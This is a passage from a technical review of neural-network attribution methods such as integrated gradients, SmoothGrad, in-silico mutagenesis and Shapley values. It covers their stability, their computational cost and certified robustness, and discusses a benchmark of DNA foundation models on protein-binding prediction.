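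Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their attribution maps matched a chosen target. In one example, they changed a photograph of a dog almost invisibly until its map looked like that of a cat. They tested the manipulation on 100 randomly selected images for each of six attribution methods. No classification changed, and the network's output typically changed by about 0.001.

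Gradients can differ sharply between nearby inputs with the same prediction because of curvature. All inputs with the same prediction form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient turns sharply wherever the surface bends sharply. The function min(x₁, x₂) is an extreme case. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the whole score to the smaller feature. The prediction is 1 at both (1, 1.001) and (1.001, 1), but the whole score moves from x₁ to x₂.

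Both sets of scores are correct, and Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results. The gradient accurately describes the network's sensitivity before and after the change, so the fragility lies in the network and not in the method. Requiring strict stability would therefore penalise a method for describing the network accurately. The requirement is reasonable for a reader who wants a summary of the whole neighbourhood. Shapley values, for example, meet it because they are the same at both inputs.

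Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the gradient's direction can change by at most β × C × distance, where distance is measured along the surface and C depends on the network's weights. β controls how sharply each unit bends, and at very large β the unit approaches a ReLU. Lowering β tightens the limit. When they replaced the ReLUs with these smoother units for computing scores only, they recovered the original maps from the manipulated images. The smoothed maps were also much harder to manipulate when an attacker targeted them directly. For a network with a single ReLU layer, their smoothing gives the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies, but needs only one pass. As with SmoothGrad, the scores describe a smoother version of the model.

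Later work changed the model itself. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, studied networks trained to keep their answers under small malicious changes to the input. They compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest point where the network's answer would switch. The average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary ImageNet network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robustly trained ones. The gradient at the input was therefore a better guide to what would change the answer in the robust networks. Robust training improves the maps by producing a different network, so it helps scientists who have yet to train a model more than those who have to explain an existing one.

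None of these attacks carries over directly to DNA, because a letter can't be changed by a small amount such as 3%. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest discrete inputs as a possible defence. The curvature still matters, because a gradient measured next to a kink is no more informative for a sequence than for a photograph.

### Training the same network again

Accuracy is a poor guide to which trained network will give good attribution maps. Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, found on artificial regulatory DNA that better predictions on new sequences did not imply better saliency maps. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022), in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, trained 390 networks with different designs, training methods and random starting weights.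 They kept the 327 that ranked positive sequences above negative ones at least 97% of the time. For each, they divided the average score at planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. A ratio below 1 means the strongest false positives scored higher on average than the planted motifs.

| Training method | First-layer units | Batch normalisation | Accuracy of ranking | Signal-to-noise ratio |
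|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to inputs | Exponential | Yes | 0.981 | 2.979 |
| Standard | Exponential | Yes | 0.974 | 2.445 |
| Noise added to inputs | ReLU | No | 0.982 | 0.943 |
| Adversarial (trained on deliberately altered inputs) | ReLU | No | 0.973 | 0.471 |

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training. Each row averages several training runs, so the table shows the effect of the design but not the variation between runs of the same design. The choice of first-layer unit mattered most. In the full results, the exponential version had the higher ratio in all 13 pairs of designs that differ only in this unit. A scientist who picked the third network over the second because it predicts slightly better would get a much worse map.

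Real DNA has no planted motifs to compare the maps with, so the researchers propose choosing networks by how consistent their maps are across many sequences, reasoning that motifs recur and noise doesn't. One of their two measures collects the six-letter words in the highest-scoring 10% of each sequence and computes how far their frequencies differ from those in the sequences as a whole. The other does something similar with local patterns of scores, and it completely separated the exponential networks from the ReLU networks.

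Within the ReLU group, however, the second measure was a weak guide. The design that combined batch normalisation with standard mixup training, which blends pairs of training examples, had the second-lowest consistency of the 13 ReLU designs but the second-highest signal-to-noise ratio. The researchers also warn that a network that learns a few motifs well can look more consistent than one that learns many. In their comparison of 26 networks trained on ATAC-seq data, the most accurate networks did not have the most consistent maps. Without known motifs, nobody can tell whether the more consistent networks had learned the biology better or had just learned less of it.

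Correlated features make such disagreement likely. Suppose a GATA motif and a TAL1 motif nearly always occur together in the training sequences. A network can use the first, the second or half of each and predict equally well. For a sequence with both motifs and a baseline with neither, the IG scores for GATA and TAL1 would be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5, depending on which solution the network learned. Small differences in the starting weights can determine which motif a network learns first, after which learning the other does little to reduce the remaining error. The loan model could likewise have used income, taxes or a mix of the two.

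In a 2026 preprint that has not gone through peer review, Caraker and colleagues, three independent researchers, argue that no ranking of features over a whole dataset can match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. If one training run produces a model that relies more on feature 1 and another run produces one that relies more on feature 2, any fixed order for the pair contradicts one of the two models.

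The argument is valid and almost immediate, and the researchers checked it with a program that verifies proofs. Its conclusion depends on the premise that training produces both kinds of model. That is plausible when two features are interchangeable, but for neural networks the preprint's claim holds only if training makes one feature in each group dominant. When one feature predicts the outcome slightly better, networks may favour it nearly every time, and the ranking may be stable. The argument also concerns overall rankings, so it doesn't show that the attribution map for a particular sequence must change.

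Choices that seem technical can change a model's explanations, as retraining from a new random start can. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that explanations obtained with two different ways of measuring distance in the data may not be interchangeable, even when the classifiers perform similarly.

### Averaging over several models

One remedy is to train several networks and average their maps. Random variation between training runs is then divided by the square root of the number of networks. If a background letter's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 25 networks has a standard deviation of only 0.04, but requires 25 times as much computation. For the two motifs that occur together, the average score of each approaches 0.5. Caraker and colleagues recommend this averaging and accept that interchangeable features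 end up tied.

An averaged score can be very stable without describing any of the networks. If half of them use only the GATA motif and half use only the TAL1 motif, the average gives both motifs equal importance, which is wrong for every network. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the explanations and keeping the original model for predictions. This shows a scientist what the training procedure tends to find in the data, but it could give the wrong answer to a doctor who wants to know why the model in use gave a particular patient a high risk.

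Averaging the networks' predictions as well as their scores removes this mismatch. For gradients, and for IG with a fixed baseline, the average of the networks' scores is exactly the score of a combined model that outputs their average prediction. The averaged map is therefore as faithful to the combined model as the method allows, though it still has the weaknesses of IG or of the gradient.

Averaging attribution maps across retrained networks does not remove errors that all the networks share. Every network trained on the ATAC-seq data of Pampari and colleagues would probably learn the cutting preferences of the enzyme Tn5, and the average of 50 maps would show them clearly. Likewise, if every run uses an all-zeros baseline that hides a feature, the average hides it too. Agreement between retrained networks is evidence that a score does not depend on the random initialization. Scores for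 variants that are inherited together, as in models of height, can fail even that check.

The average also hides whether the networks agree. Two motifs that each score 0.5 in every network have the same average as two motifs that each score 1 in half the networks and 0 in the other half. In the first case, every network uses both motifs. In the second, the data did not determine which one to use, and finding out which the protein needs requires an experiment that breaks each motif separately. The standard deviation across networks can be computed from the same scores and distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

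## The computational cost of robust attributions

Averaging over retrained networks multiplies the computation needed for an attribution score, as do the other remedies for noise, and combining remedies multiplies these factors together. IG with 20 steps takes 20 passes, and SmoothGrad with 25 noisy copies takes 25. Running IG on each of the 25 copies takes 500 passes, and repeating that for ten retrained networks takes 5,000.

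| Method | Passes for one input | What the passes pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | The slope at the input |
| IG, 20 steps | 20 | The average slope between baseline and input |
| SmoothGrad, 25 copies | 25 | The slope of a blurred model |
| SmoothGrad over IG | 500 | Both averages |
| The same over ten retrained networks | 5,000 | Less dependence on the random starting weights |
| ISM, 200 letters | 600 | The effect of every single-letter change |
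| ISM, 1,048,576 letters | About 3.1 million | The same |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 features | About 1 million | The average effect over every order of adding features |
| Exact Shapley values, 200 features | About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | The same |

The ISM entries leave out the one pass for the original sequence. The longest ISM entry uses the input length of AlphaGenome, a DNA model from Google DeepMind. If each pass took one second, a full ISM map of one such input would take 36 days on a single processor. Exact Shapley values need a prediction for every subset of the features, so each extra feature doubles the number of predictions. Sarpong and Commey say that the computation that attribution methods need spans seven orders of magnitude, and exact Shapley values exceed that range at 24 features. Decision trees are an exception because the TreeSHAP algorithm uses their structure to avoid listing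 the subsets.

ISM and Shapley values only run the network forward, while a gradient pass also runs it backward and usually takes two or three times as long in total. Retraining adds further computation. Training one network on 20,000 sequences for 50 rounds takes a million passes, so training ten networks takes ten million. This is far more than the 5,000 passes needed to explain a single sequence, but far less than the 500 million needed to explain 100,000 sequences.

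### Steps along the path

An average over K points approximates the integral in IG. For the two redundant binding sites, the slope drops from 1 to 0 halfway along the line, so the exact score is 0.5.

With K = 20, a program that measures the slope at the right-hand end of each step uses α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. Nine of these points lie below 0.5. The tenth lies exactly on the corner, where most software sets the slope to 0, so each site gets 9/20 = 0.45. A program that measures at the midpoints uses α = 0.025, 0.075 and so on. Ten of these points lie below 0.5, so each site gets 0.50.

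The midpoints are exact here only because the corner falls on the boundary between two steps. If the corner were at 0.52, they would still give 0.50. When the slope jumps once by 1, the error is at most 1/K with right-hand ends and 1/(2K) with midpoints, so doubling the number of steps halves the worst-case error.

A completeness check catches the first program's error, since its scores add up to 0.90 instead of 1. But a correct total does not guarantee correct scores. The model min(x₁, 0.52) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.52) has IG scores of 0.52 and 0.48 for the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Approximating IG with 20 midpoints gives 0.50 for each, so both scores are wrong even though they add up to 1. Running IG again with more steps would reveal the error.

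Random points are much less efficient than evenly spaced ones. Gradient SHAP uses random points, so for the redundant sites it averages a random mixture of 0s and 1s. With 20 points and a single baseline, the typical error is 0.5/√20 = 0.11. Reducing this to 0.025, the largest error with 20 evenly spaced midpoints, takes 400 random points.

### The price of random averaging

SmoothGrad has no evenly spaced alternative, because its noise moves hundreds or thousands of features at once. Its error therefore falls as slowly as in the sawtooth model, where halving it took four times as many copies. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, use a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality to turn this into a required number of copies:

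m = (range)² × ln(2/δ) ÷ (2t²)

Here t is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and the range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores one copy can have. In the sawtooth model, the slope is always 2.024 or −0.024, so the range is 2.048. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability takes 774 copies, and an error of at most 0.05 takes 3,095. The formula gives a conservative count because it uses only the range. For this model, where the two slopes are about equally common, roughly 400 copies are enough for an error of 0.1. Keeping the errors of 200 such scores all within 0.1 with 95% probability takes 1,885 copies by the formula, only 2.4 times as many as for one score.

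Nobody knows the range of a real network's gradients, and Binder and colleagues show that the known limits on that range grow with the size of the network's weights. They studied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the prediction among the units of each layer in turn, working backward to the input. In one version of LRP, every feature's share lies between 0 and 1 however large the weights are, so the formula requires 185 copies for an error of 0.1.

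If 200 letters share a total score of 1, their average score is 0.005. Limiting the error to 0.005 takes 73,778 copies by the same formula, though fewer would be enough if the scores vary little between copies. In versions of LRP that also allow negative shares, the limit on the range at least doubles with each layer. For a ten-layer network, the setting that weights negative shares by 1 gives a limit of 786,432, which is so large that the formula is useless.

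Binder and colleagues add that this independence from the weights is why randomising the network from the output down changes LRP maps little. The property that lets LRP maps be averaged with little computation therefore also makes them less sensitive to what the network has learned.

Adding copies also doesn't remove an error that all the copies share. Suppose a researcher applies SmoothGrad over IG to the redundant sites and measures slopes at the right-hand ends of 20 steps. The noise moves the corner from copy to copy, and each site's score is on average half a step too low, at about 0.475, whether the researcher uses 25 copies or 25,000. Measuring slopes at the midpoints instead fixes the error without extra computation.

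A more stable map is also not necessarily a better one. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared six methods on six image networks trained on ImageNet. SmoothGrad, with 50 copies, was more stable than IG on all six networks by two of their three stability measures and on four networks by the third, but it had the lowest insertion score of the six methods on every network. Measuring stability also takes a lot of computation. They altered each of 100 images 50 times, which at 200 steps per map comes to a million passes for each path-based method on each network.

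### Paying for a guarantee

Researchers can also use noisy copies to prove that an attribution map is stable. The technique, randomised smoothing, comes from work on classifiers. It takes the classifier's answer on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common one. If the vote is lopsided enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input smaller than a certain radius can alter the result. The formula, as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives it, is

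R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the winning answer, p_B is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, so the vote becomes less lopsided.

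An attribution score is a number, so it has to become a question that the technique can decide by vote, such as whether a pixel belongs to the highest-scoring 10%. The 2025 paper does this by treating attribution as segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, and certifying each pixel separately. Because the question has only two possible answers, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

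Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because a finite number of copies cannot prove that the probability is exactly 1. The next table assumes that every copy gives the same answer, with σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on the probability | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

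Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. Each copy also needs its own attribution map, so 10,000 copies take 10,000 passes with saliency and 200,000 with 20-step IG.

These radii are small in practice. The radius is the straight-line distance between two inputs, so it combines the changes to all features. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they are scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.95 covers a change of about 0.0025 to every value, or 0.6 units on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Ghorbani and colleagues disrupted attribution maps with changes of 8 units. For one-hot DNA, replacing one letter moves the input by √2, or about 1.41, so no radius in the table covers a single mutation. With 10,000 copies, covering one mutation would take noise with a standard deviation of 0.44 on values that are all 0 or 1. Replacing letters at random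 would be a more natural form of noise for DNA, and a guarantee based on it could be stated as a number of changed letters.

The guarantee also loses detail, because the yes-or-no labels discard the sizes of the scores. If a pixel is in the top 10% for 55% of 1,000 copies, its certified radius is almost zero, so pixels near the cut-off get no useful guarantee. The guarantee applies to the smoothed map, which can differ from the map for the original input.

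The methods differ mainly in what they certify. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced a sparsified version of SmoothGrad with an easily computed certificate and tested it on ImageNet. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses uniform noise and finds the certificate by solving an optimisation problem. It reports that an earlier smoothing bound for outputs with many parts was too loose to be meaningful for attributions. It also says that no valid certificate for attributions based on randomised smoothing existed before, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper. The 2025 paper certifies single pixels, on the grounds that earlier bounds described a whole image and were hard to interpret.

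*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies the idea to circuits, which are subsets of a network's internal components that researchers usually select by scoring the components on a dataset. The paper certifies that the selection stays the same under a limited number of edits to that dataset. A catalogue of motifs could use this guarantee, since it should not depend on a few particular sequences. But the researcher would have to repeat the whole discovery procedure many times, whereas certifying one map only requires recomputing that map.

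Any certificate covers only stability, so even an uninformative method that scores every letter 1 would have an unlimited radius.

### Faster mutagenesis

ISM repeats much of its computation because each altered sequence differs from the original in only one letter. In a convolutional network, a pattern detector 19 letters wide covers any given letter in at most 19 of its positions. A mutation in a 200-letter sequence therefore leaves at least 90% of the first layer's output unchanged, and the program fastISM reuses such unchanged output. The saving shrinks in deeper layers, where each unit depends on more of the sequence, and disappears in layers that connect every position to every other.

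Gradients offer a more general shortcut. Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, trained networks to distinguish protein-coding RNA from non-coding RNA. To estimate the effect of changing a letter to G, their method averages gradients along a path from the sequence toward one made entirely of Gs, stopping after a set fraction of the distance. It does the same for the other three letters. With eight steps per letter, it takes 32 passes per sequence, whereas ISM takes up to 3,600 for the longest sequences they used. They ran it on about 52,000 sequences in slightly more than a day of GPU time and estimated that ISM would take 7 to 22 times as long. That ratio is far smaller than the ratio of passes, partly because ISM needs no backward passes and many sequences are shorter than the maximum.

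The gradient estimates matched ISM acceptably for a network that learned only to classify the RNA, but relatively poorly for one that also learned to translate it into protein.

| | Classification only | Classification and translation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of prediction (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 0.911 | 0.961 |
| Agreement of ISM scores between retrained copies | 0.526 | 0.857 |
| Agreement of gradient estimates with ISM, averaged over coding sequences | 0.997 | 0.830 |

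The shortcut was therefore least accurate on the network that scientists would most want to explain. The last row overstates its accuracy, because averaging over sequences hides errors in individual ones. Valencia and Hendrix recommend checking gradient estimates against ISM before relying on them, which requires only a sample of sequences. They also suggest using the estimates to choose sequences for closer study.

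### Better use of each gradient

Spacing the steps of IG unevenly could reduce the number of passes, since much of the path contributes little. Myana and colleagues tracked the predictions for 100 ImageNet images along the path from a black image. The predictions stayed flat, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. A few forward passes can locate the region of rapid change, and the researcher can then compute the gradients there. For the redundant sites, one gradient anywhere on the first half of the path gives the exact answer.

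A flat prediction can hide contributions that cancel. For f = x₁ − x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the prediction is 0 along the whole path, but the IG scores are 1 and −1. A rule that skips stretches of the path where the prediction is flat would miss both.

Yang and colleagues proposed Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) in 2023. It follows the same path as IG but, to suppress noise, divides the change in the prediction at each step among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. It takes no more passes than IG. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) repeated the original experiments with ten image networks and between 33,000 and 39,000 ImageNet photographs per network. The results mostly matched the original claims that IDGI improves on the methods it builds on.

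They also varied the number of steps from 8 to 128 and found that IDGI is more sensitive to this choice than IG. They attribute this to IDGI treating the function as a straight line over each step, which is less accurate when the steps are longer. The completeness check can't detect this error. The shares at each step add up to the whole change in the prediction over that step, so the total is exactly right even with a single step.

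Myana and colleagues' method, ERIG, modifies IDGI by replacing the squared gradient g² with exp(g²/τ). A larger τ spreads the score more evenly over the features, and they found τ = 3 effective on several networks. Each step takes about 25% more computation than with IG. Three small models, with every input feature set to 1 and a baseline of 0, show that neither IDGI nor ERIG estimates the same quantity as IG.

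| Model | IG | IDGI | ERIG (τ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 5x₂ | 2 and 5 | 0.97 and 6.03 | 0.01 and 6.99 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂), with an unused x₃ | 0.5, 0.5 and 0 | 0.5, 0.5 and 0 | 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26 |

ERIG gives a score of 0.26 to a feature that the model doesn't use, because exp(0) is 1. IDGI doesn't account for how far each feature is from its baseline, so for one-hot DNA it can give a nonzero score to a letter that is absent from both the sequence and the baseline.

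Myana and colleagues report that ERIG is on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method. Most of that lead comes from measures of how far the map moves in absolute terms, which favour any method with small scores, such as one that spreads each step's change over 150,000 numbers. On their ImageNet networks, ERIG's lead over the next-best method was 31 to 200 times on one absolute measure, but 1.4 to 13 times on the measure that divides by the size of the map. ERIG also marked the outlines of objects more accurately on average, but its lead on deletion and insertion tests was only 0.44%. Those tests depend only on the order of the scores, so they cannot detect a wrong size like the 0.26. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise and high stability do not guarantee faithfulness.

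### Explaining fewer inputs

Another way to save is to leave some inputs unexplained. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the idea that explanations are least reliable where the model has seen too little data. They estimate this uncertainty from how much the predictions vary between the trees of a random forest, or between repeated runs of a network with random units switched off. They then explain only the inputs with low uncertainty. The cost relative to explaining everything is

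m/d + (1 − ν)

where m is the number of passes for the uncertainty estimate, d is the number for one explanation and ν is the fraction of inputs skipped. They used 50 passes for the uncertainty of a small neural network and 5,000 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions on thousands of altered copies. Skipping half the inputs then costs 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51 of the full amount.

Stability here is how closely the feature ranking for an input matches the rankings for noisy versions of it, where 1 means the order is the same.

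| Dataset | Random forest with TreeSHAP: all inputs | The same, half skipped | Neural network with LIME: all inputs | The same, half skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Bean varieties | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice varieties | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

Stability rose in five of the six comparisons and fell slightly in the other. For the rice data with the random forest, every remaining explanation met the stability threshold, but 43% of all stable explanations had been skipped.

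The saving also depends on the explanation taking a lot of compute. With 50-step IG and 50 passes for the uncertainty, skipping half the inputs takes, by this formula, 50/50 + 0.5 = 1.5 times the compute of explaining them all. Forward-only passes for the uncertainty would reduce this somewhat. With SmoothGrad over IG at 500 passes, the ratio is 0.6. A researcher who already has ten retrained networks can get the uncertainty from their predictions with almost no extra compute.

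Mikriukov and colleagues also argue that explanations are more faithful when uncertainty is low, because replacing the top features with typical values changed those predictions more. The evidence for this is weaker than for stability. They measured the change in log-odds, and a confident prediction has further to fall than one near the middle, so it could change more even if both sets of scores were equally faithful. Skipping uncertain inputs has another drawback for scientists, since unusual sequences may be both the most uncertain and the most interesting. When every input needs an explanation, Mikriukov and colleagues propose using a method that needs little compute for the confident predictions and a more compute-intensive one for the rest.

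### Errors that remain at any budget

More passes bring the scores closer to the chosen method's exact result, but that result can be wrong. If the baseline already contains one of the two redundant sites, IG gives both sites a score of 0 whether it takes 20 steps or a million. A researcher with 500 passes could take 500 steps from one baseline, which reduces the worst-case midpoint error from 0.025 at 20 steps to 0.001. Taking 20 steps from each of 25 baselines instead would show whether the scores depend on the baseline, which can change them from 0.5 to 0.

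Running more passes also does not remove a shortcut in the model, just as averaging over retrained networks would not remove the effect of Tn5's cutting preferences.

Using more compute for attributions also doesn't help when a direct query to the model would answer the question. Predicting the effect of one variant takes two forward passes, even when the input is a million letters long, so the 28 fetal variants that Liu and colleagues singled out take 56 passes per network.

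## Attributions for models of protein binding to DNA

Protein binding is a good way to test attribution scores on real data, because biologists already know the motifs of many proteins and many of their binding sites in the genome. When a method gives a known site a low score, however, the reason is hard to identify. The scores may not reflect how the network works, the network may not use the site, or the list of known sites may be a poor guide to what matters. Zhou and colleagues ran a large test of this kind alongside their survey of published studies, and every method did badly on part of it. Some of these failures were due to the networks and the tests rather than the methods.

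### Five proteins as stress tests

Zhou and colleagues picked five proteins. CTCF and MAX were meant to be easy cases because their motifs are strong. SP1 binds in GC-rich DNA, and TBP (the TATA-binding protein) binds in AT-rich promoters, the regions where cells start copying genes into RNA. These two tested whether the scores identify a motif or only reflect the local mix of letters. GATA1 tested precision, because its motif is only about six letters long.

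The positive examples were ChIP-seq peaks from ENCODE, a public collection of genomic experiments. The negatives were regions without a peak, matched to the positives by chromosome and length. The training set had about 289,000 sequences and the test set 11,500, with chromosome 9 held out for testing.

The researchers then adapted three genomic foundation models to the task. These are large networks pretrained on a great deal of unlabeled DNA. DNABERT-2 is a transformer, HyenaDNA uses long convolutions, and NTv3 combines the two. For each prediction, the researchers computed scores with DeepLIFT, IG, ISM, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian (CJ), which measures how strongly changing one letter affects the model's predictions of the letters at other positions.

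The known sites came from UniBind, a database that combines ChIP-seq peaks with a computational search for each protein's motif. It lists a site in 88,818 of the sequences across the training, validation and test sets, but the paper's description of the overlap test mentions only positive test sequences. If the test used only those, and half of the test sequences were positives, the SP1 result is based on about 56 sequences and the TBP result on about 77.

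### How much the methods disagree

Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of methods by computing the rank correlation between the absolute values of their scores across the whole sequence. Averaged over all models and proteins, the highest correlation was 0.373, for ISM and LIME, and the lowest they mention was −0.021, for IG and CJ. They also compared each pair's lists of the 20 highest-scoring positions using Jaccard similarity, the number of positions on both lists divided by the number on either. The highest similarity was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and IG.

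The rank correlation overstates the disagreement. Suppose two methods give their highest scores to the same 20 motif letters in a 200-letter sequence, and their rankings are otherwise unrelated. They agree completely on which letters form the motif, but their rank correlation is only about 0.27 because it depends mostly on the other 180 letters.

The Jaccard similarity of 0.494 means that DeepLIFT and IG shared about 13 of their top 20 positions. Two lists of 20 with 13 positions in common contain 27 different positions, and 13/27 is 0.48. Two random lists from a 200-letter sequence would share two on average. Zhou and colleagues describe 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, which understates the overlap.

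CJ's attributions differ from the others partly because CJ describes the letters the model expects, while the other four methods explain the binding prediction. A low correlation between CJ and IG is therefore not evidence that either is unfaithful. Disagreement among the other four is harder to explain, and even the two that agreed most differed on about a third of their top positions. Agreement was low for every model and every protein, so no single network caused the disagreement.

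### Deletion curves for SP1 and TBP

In their deletion and insertion tests, Zhou and colleagues masked letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. For CTCF on NTv3, the prediction fell fastest with ISM, followed by LIME and IG, and slowest with DeepLIFT and CJ. Most of the difference between methods appeared within the first 20 to 50 positions. Across the five proteins, IG usually had the best areas under the curve on both tests, but the areas varied widely between sequences and no method was always best.

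ISM and LIME have a built-in advantage in these tests because both compute their scores by altering the input and recording the prediction, as the tests do. The comparison covers only the five methods and includes no random masking order, so it doesn't show how much better than chance any of them is.

For SP1 and TBP, every method's deletion area was close to 1, so the prediction barely changed until almost every base had been replaced with N. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that no method reliably found what drives the predictions. Insertion results were also much worse for SP1 than for the other proteins.

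Ranking by absolute score could produce this pattern even when the scores are exactly right. Suppose a network predicts SP1 binding from base composition alone. Its output is the log-odds of binding, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of binding to the probability of no binding. Each G or C adds 0.05 to the log-odds, each A or T subtracts 0.06, and an N adds nothing. A 200-letter sequence with 130 Gs and Cs has log-odds of 6.5 − 4.2 = 2.3, or a binding probability of 0.91.

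| Order of masking or restoring | Deletion area (smaller is better) | Insertion area (larger is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute score first (As and Ts) | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Random | about 0.74 | about 0.74 |
| Largest positive score first (Gs and Cs) | 0.29 | 0.92 |

The scores are the same in the first and last rows, and they describe this network perfectly. Ranking them by absolute value masks the As and Ts first, which removes the evidence against binding and raises the prediction. This ranking therefore does worse than a random one on both tests, as appears to happen in the SP1 results. Zhou and colleagues say they took absolute values for the agreement test. If they also used them to order the masking, the SP1 and TBP curves are weak evidence of whether the scores are faithful.

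The Ns may also distort the test, as black patches did in the breast-scan study of Poolpol and colleagues, because a binding network's training data contain few or no Ns. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* lists the choice between deleting, shuffling and substituting DNA letters as a technical decision that can change the result.

### Known sites that the network may not use

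Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with known sites by finding the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and computing how much of it overlapped the site. A value of 1 is a perfect match. The last column below gives results for NTv3, the most accurate of the three models.

The middle columns are a check on the network. The first shows the share of bound sequences that contain a UniBind site, assuming that half of all sequences are bound, as the nearly equal accuracy and F1 scores suggest. The second shows the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that predicts "bound" only when a sequence contains a listed site, and whose "bound" predictions are all correct.

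| Protein | Bound sequences with a listed site | Accuracy from listed sites alone | Accuracy of NTv3 | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 83% | 0.91 | 0.950 | above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 71% | 0.85 | 0.941 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| MAX | 53% | 0.76 | 0.885 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.872 | near 0 |
| TBP | 11% | 0.55 | 0.853 | near 0 |

NTv3 was far more accurate on SP1 and TBP than the listed sites could explain, so it must have used something else on most bound sequences. The overlap between the attributions and the sites also falls as the gap between the network's accuracy and the accuracy the sites could explain grows. Five proteins are too few to prove a connection, but this pattern would be expected if the attribution methods were fairly accurate and the networks made little use of the sites.

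The networks may well have relied on base composition. The negatives matched the positives for chromosome and length but not for GC content. SP1 binds in GC-rich islands, while the human genome is only about 41% G and C, so GC content alone would separate many positives from negatives. Zhou and colleagues conclude that composition confounded the explanations, but the confounding may well have happened earlier, in the choice of negatives. A faithful map of a network that relies on composition should not pick out the SP1 motif. Strong accuracy on held-out DNA does not rule out this kind of confounding. Nagai and colleagues note that models of this type predict held-out regions well but generalise unevenly.

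The list of sites is also incomplete. ChIP-seq detects proteins that attach to DNA through a partner, even where their own motif is absent. TBP, for example, is part of the machinery that starts transcription at most genes, including the many that have no TATA motif. GC-rich promoters often contain several near-copies of the SP1 motif, and a method that highlights an unlisted one scores 0 even if SP1 binds there. For GATA1, high attribution on the motif of a partner such as TAL1 would also count as a miss.

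A median overlap of 0.2 to 0.4 is better than it looks. A random stretch usually misses the site, so its median overlap is 0, and a stretch shifted four letters from a six-letter motif has an overlap of 0.33. For GATA1, the exception was CJ, whose median was near zero. MAX was an odd choice for an easy case, because its motif has a core of only six letters, CACGTG, which several related proteins also bind. DNABERT-2 had an accuracy of 0.587 on MAX, little better than guessing, so its maps for that protein were unlikely to show much with any attribution method.

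### Scores for groups of letters

GATA1 was also a test case for tokens, the units into which some models split DNA before processing it. HyenaDNA's tokens are single letters, but DNABERT-2's vary in length and often span several. For DNABERT-2, a gradient-based method gives one score to each token, so a researcher who wants a score per letter has to spread it evenly across the token's letters.

Suppose a six-letter motif straddles two six-letter tokens, with three letters in each, and both tokens matter equally. All 12 letters then get the same score, so seven six-letter stretches tie for the highest total. Their overlap with the motif ranges from 0.5 to 1 and averages 0.71. This blurring could lower precision somewhat on GATA1, but it couldn't reduce the overlap for SP1 and TBP to zero. It doesn't explain the disagreement between methods either, because the methods also disagreed on HyenaDNA.

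Tokens cause more trouble for methods that alter the input. Changing one letter to N or to another letter can change where DNABERT-2's tokens begin and end, which also changes the tokens for neighbouring letters. Some other models use overlapping tokens, so each letter belongs to up to six of them. *Decoding promoter activity from DNA sequence using pre-trained language models* gives SHAP scores to whole six-letter tokens and leaves out LIME because altering overlapping tokens can change the surrounding sequence.

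### Planted motifs in realistic backgrounds

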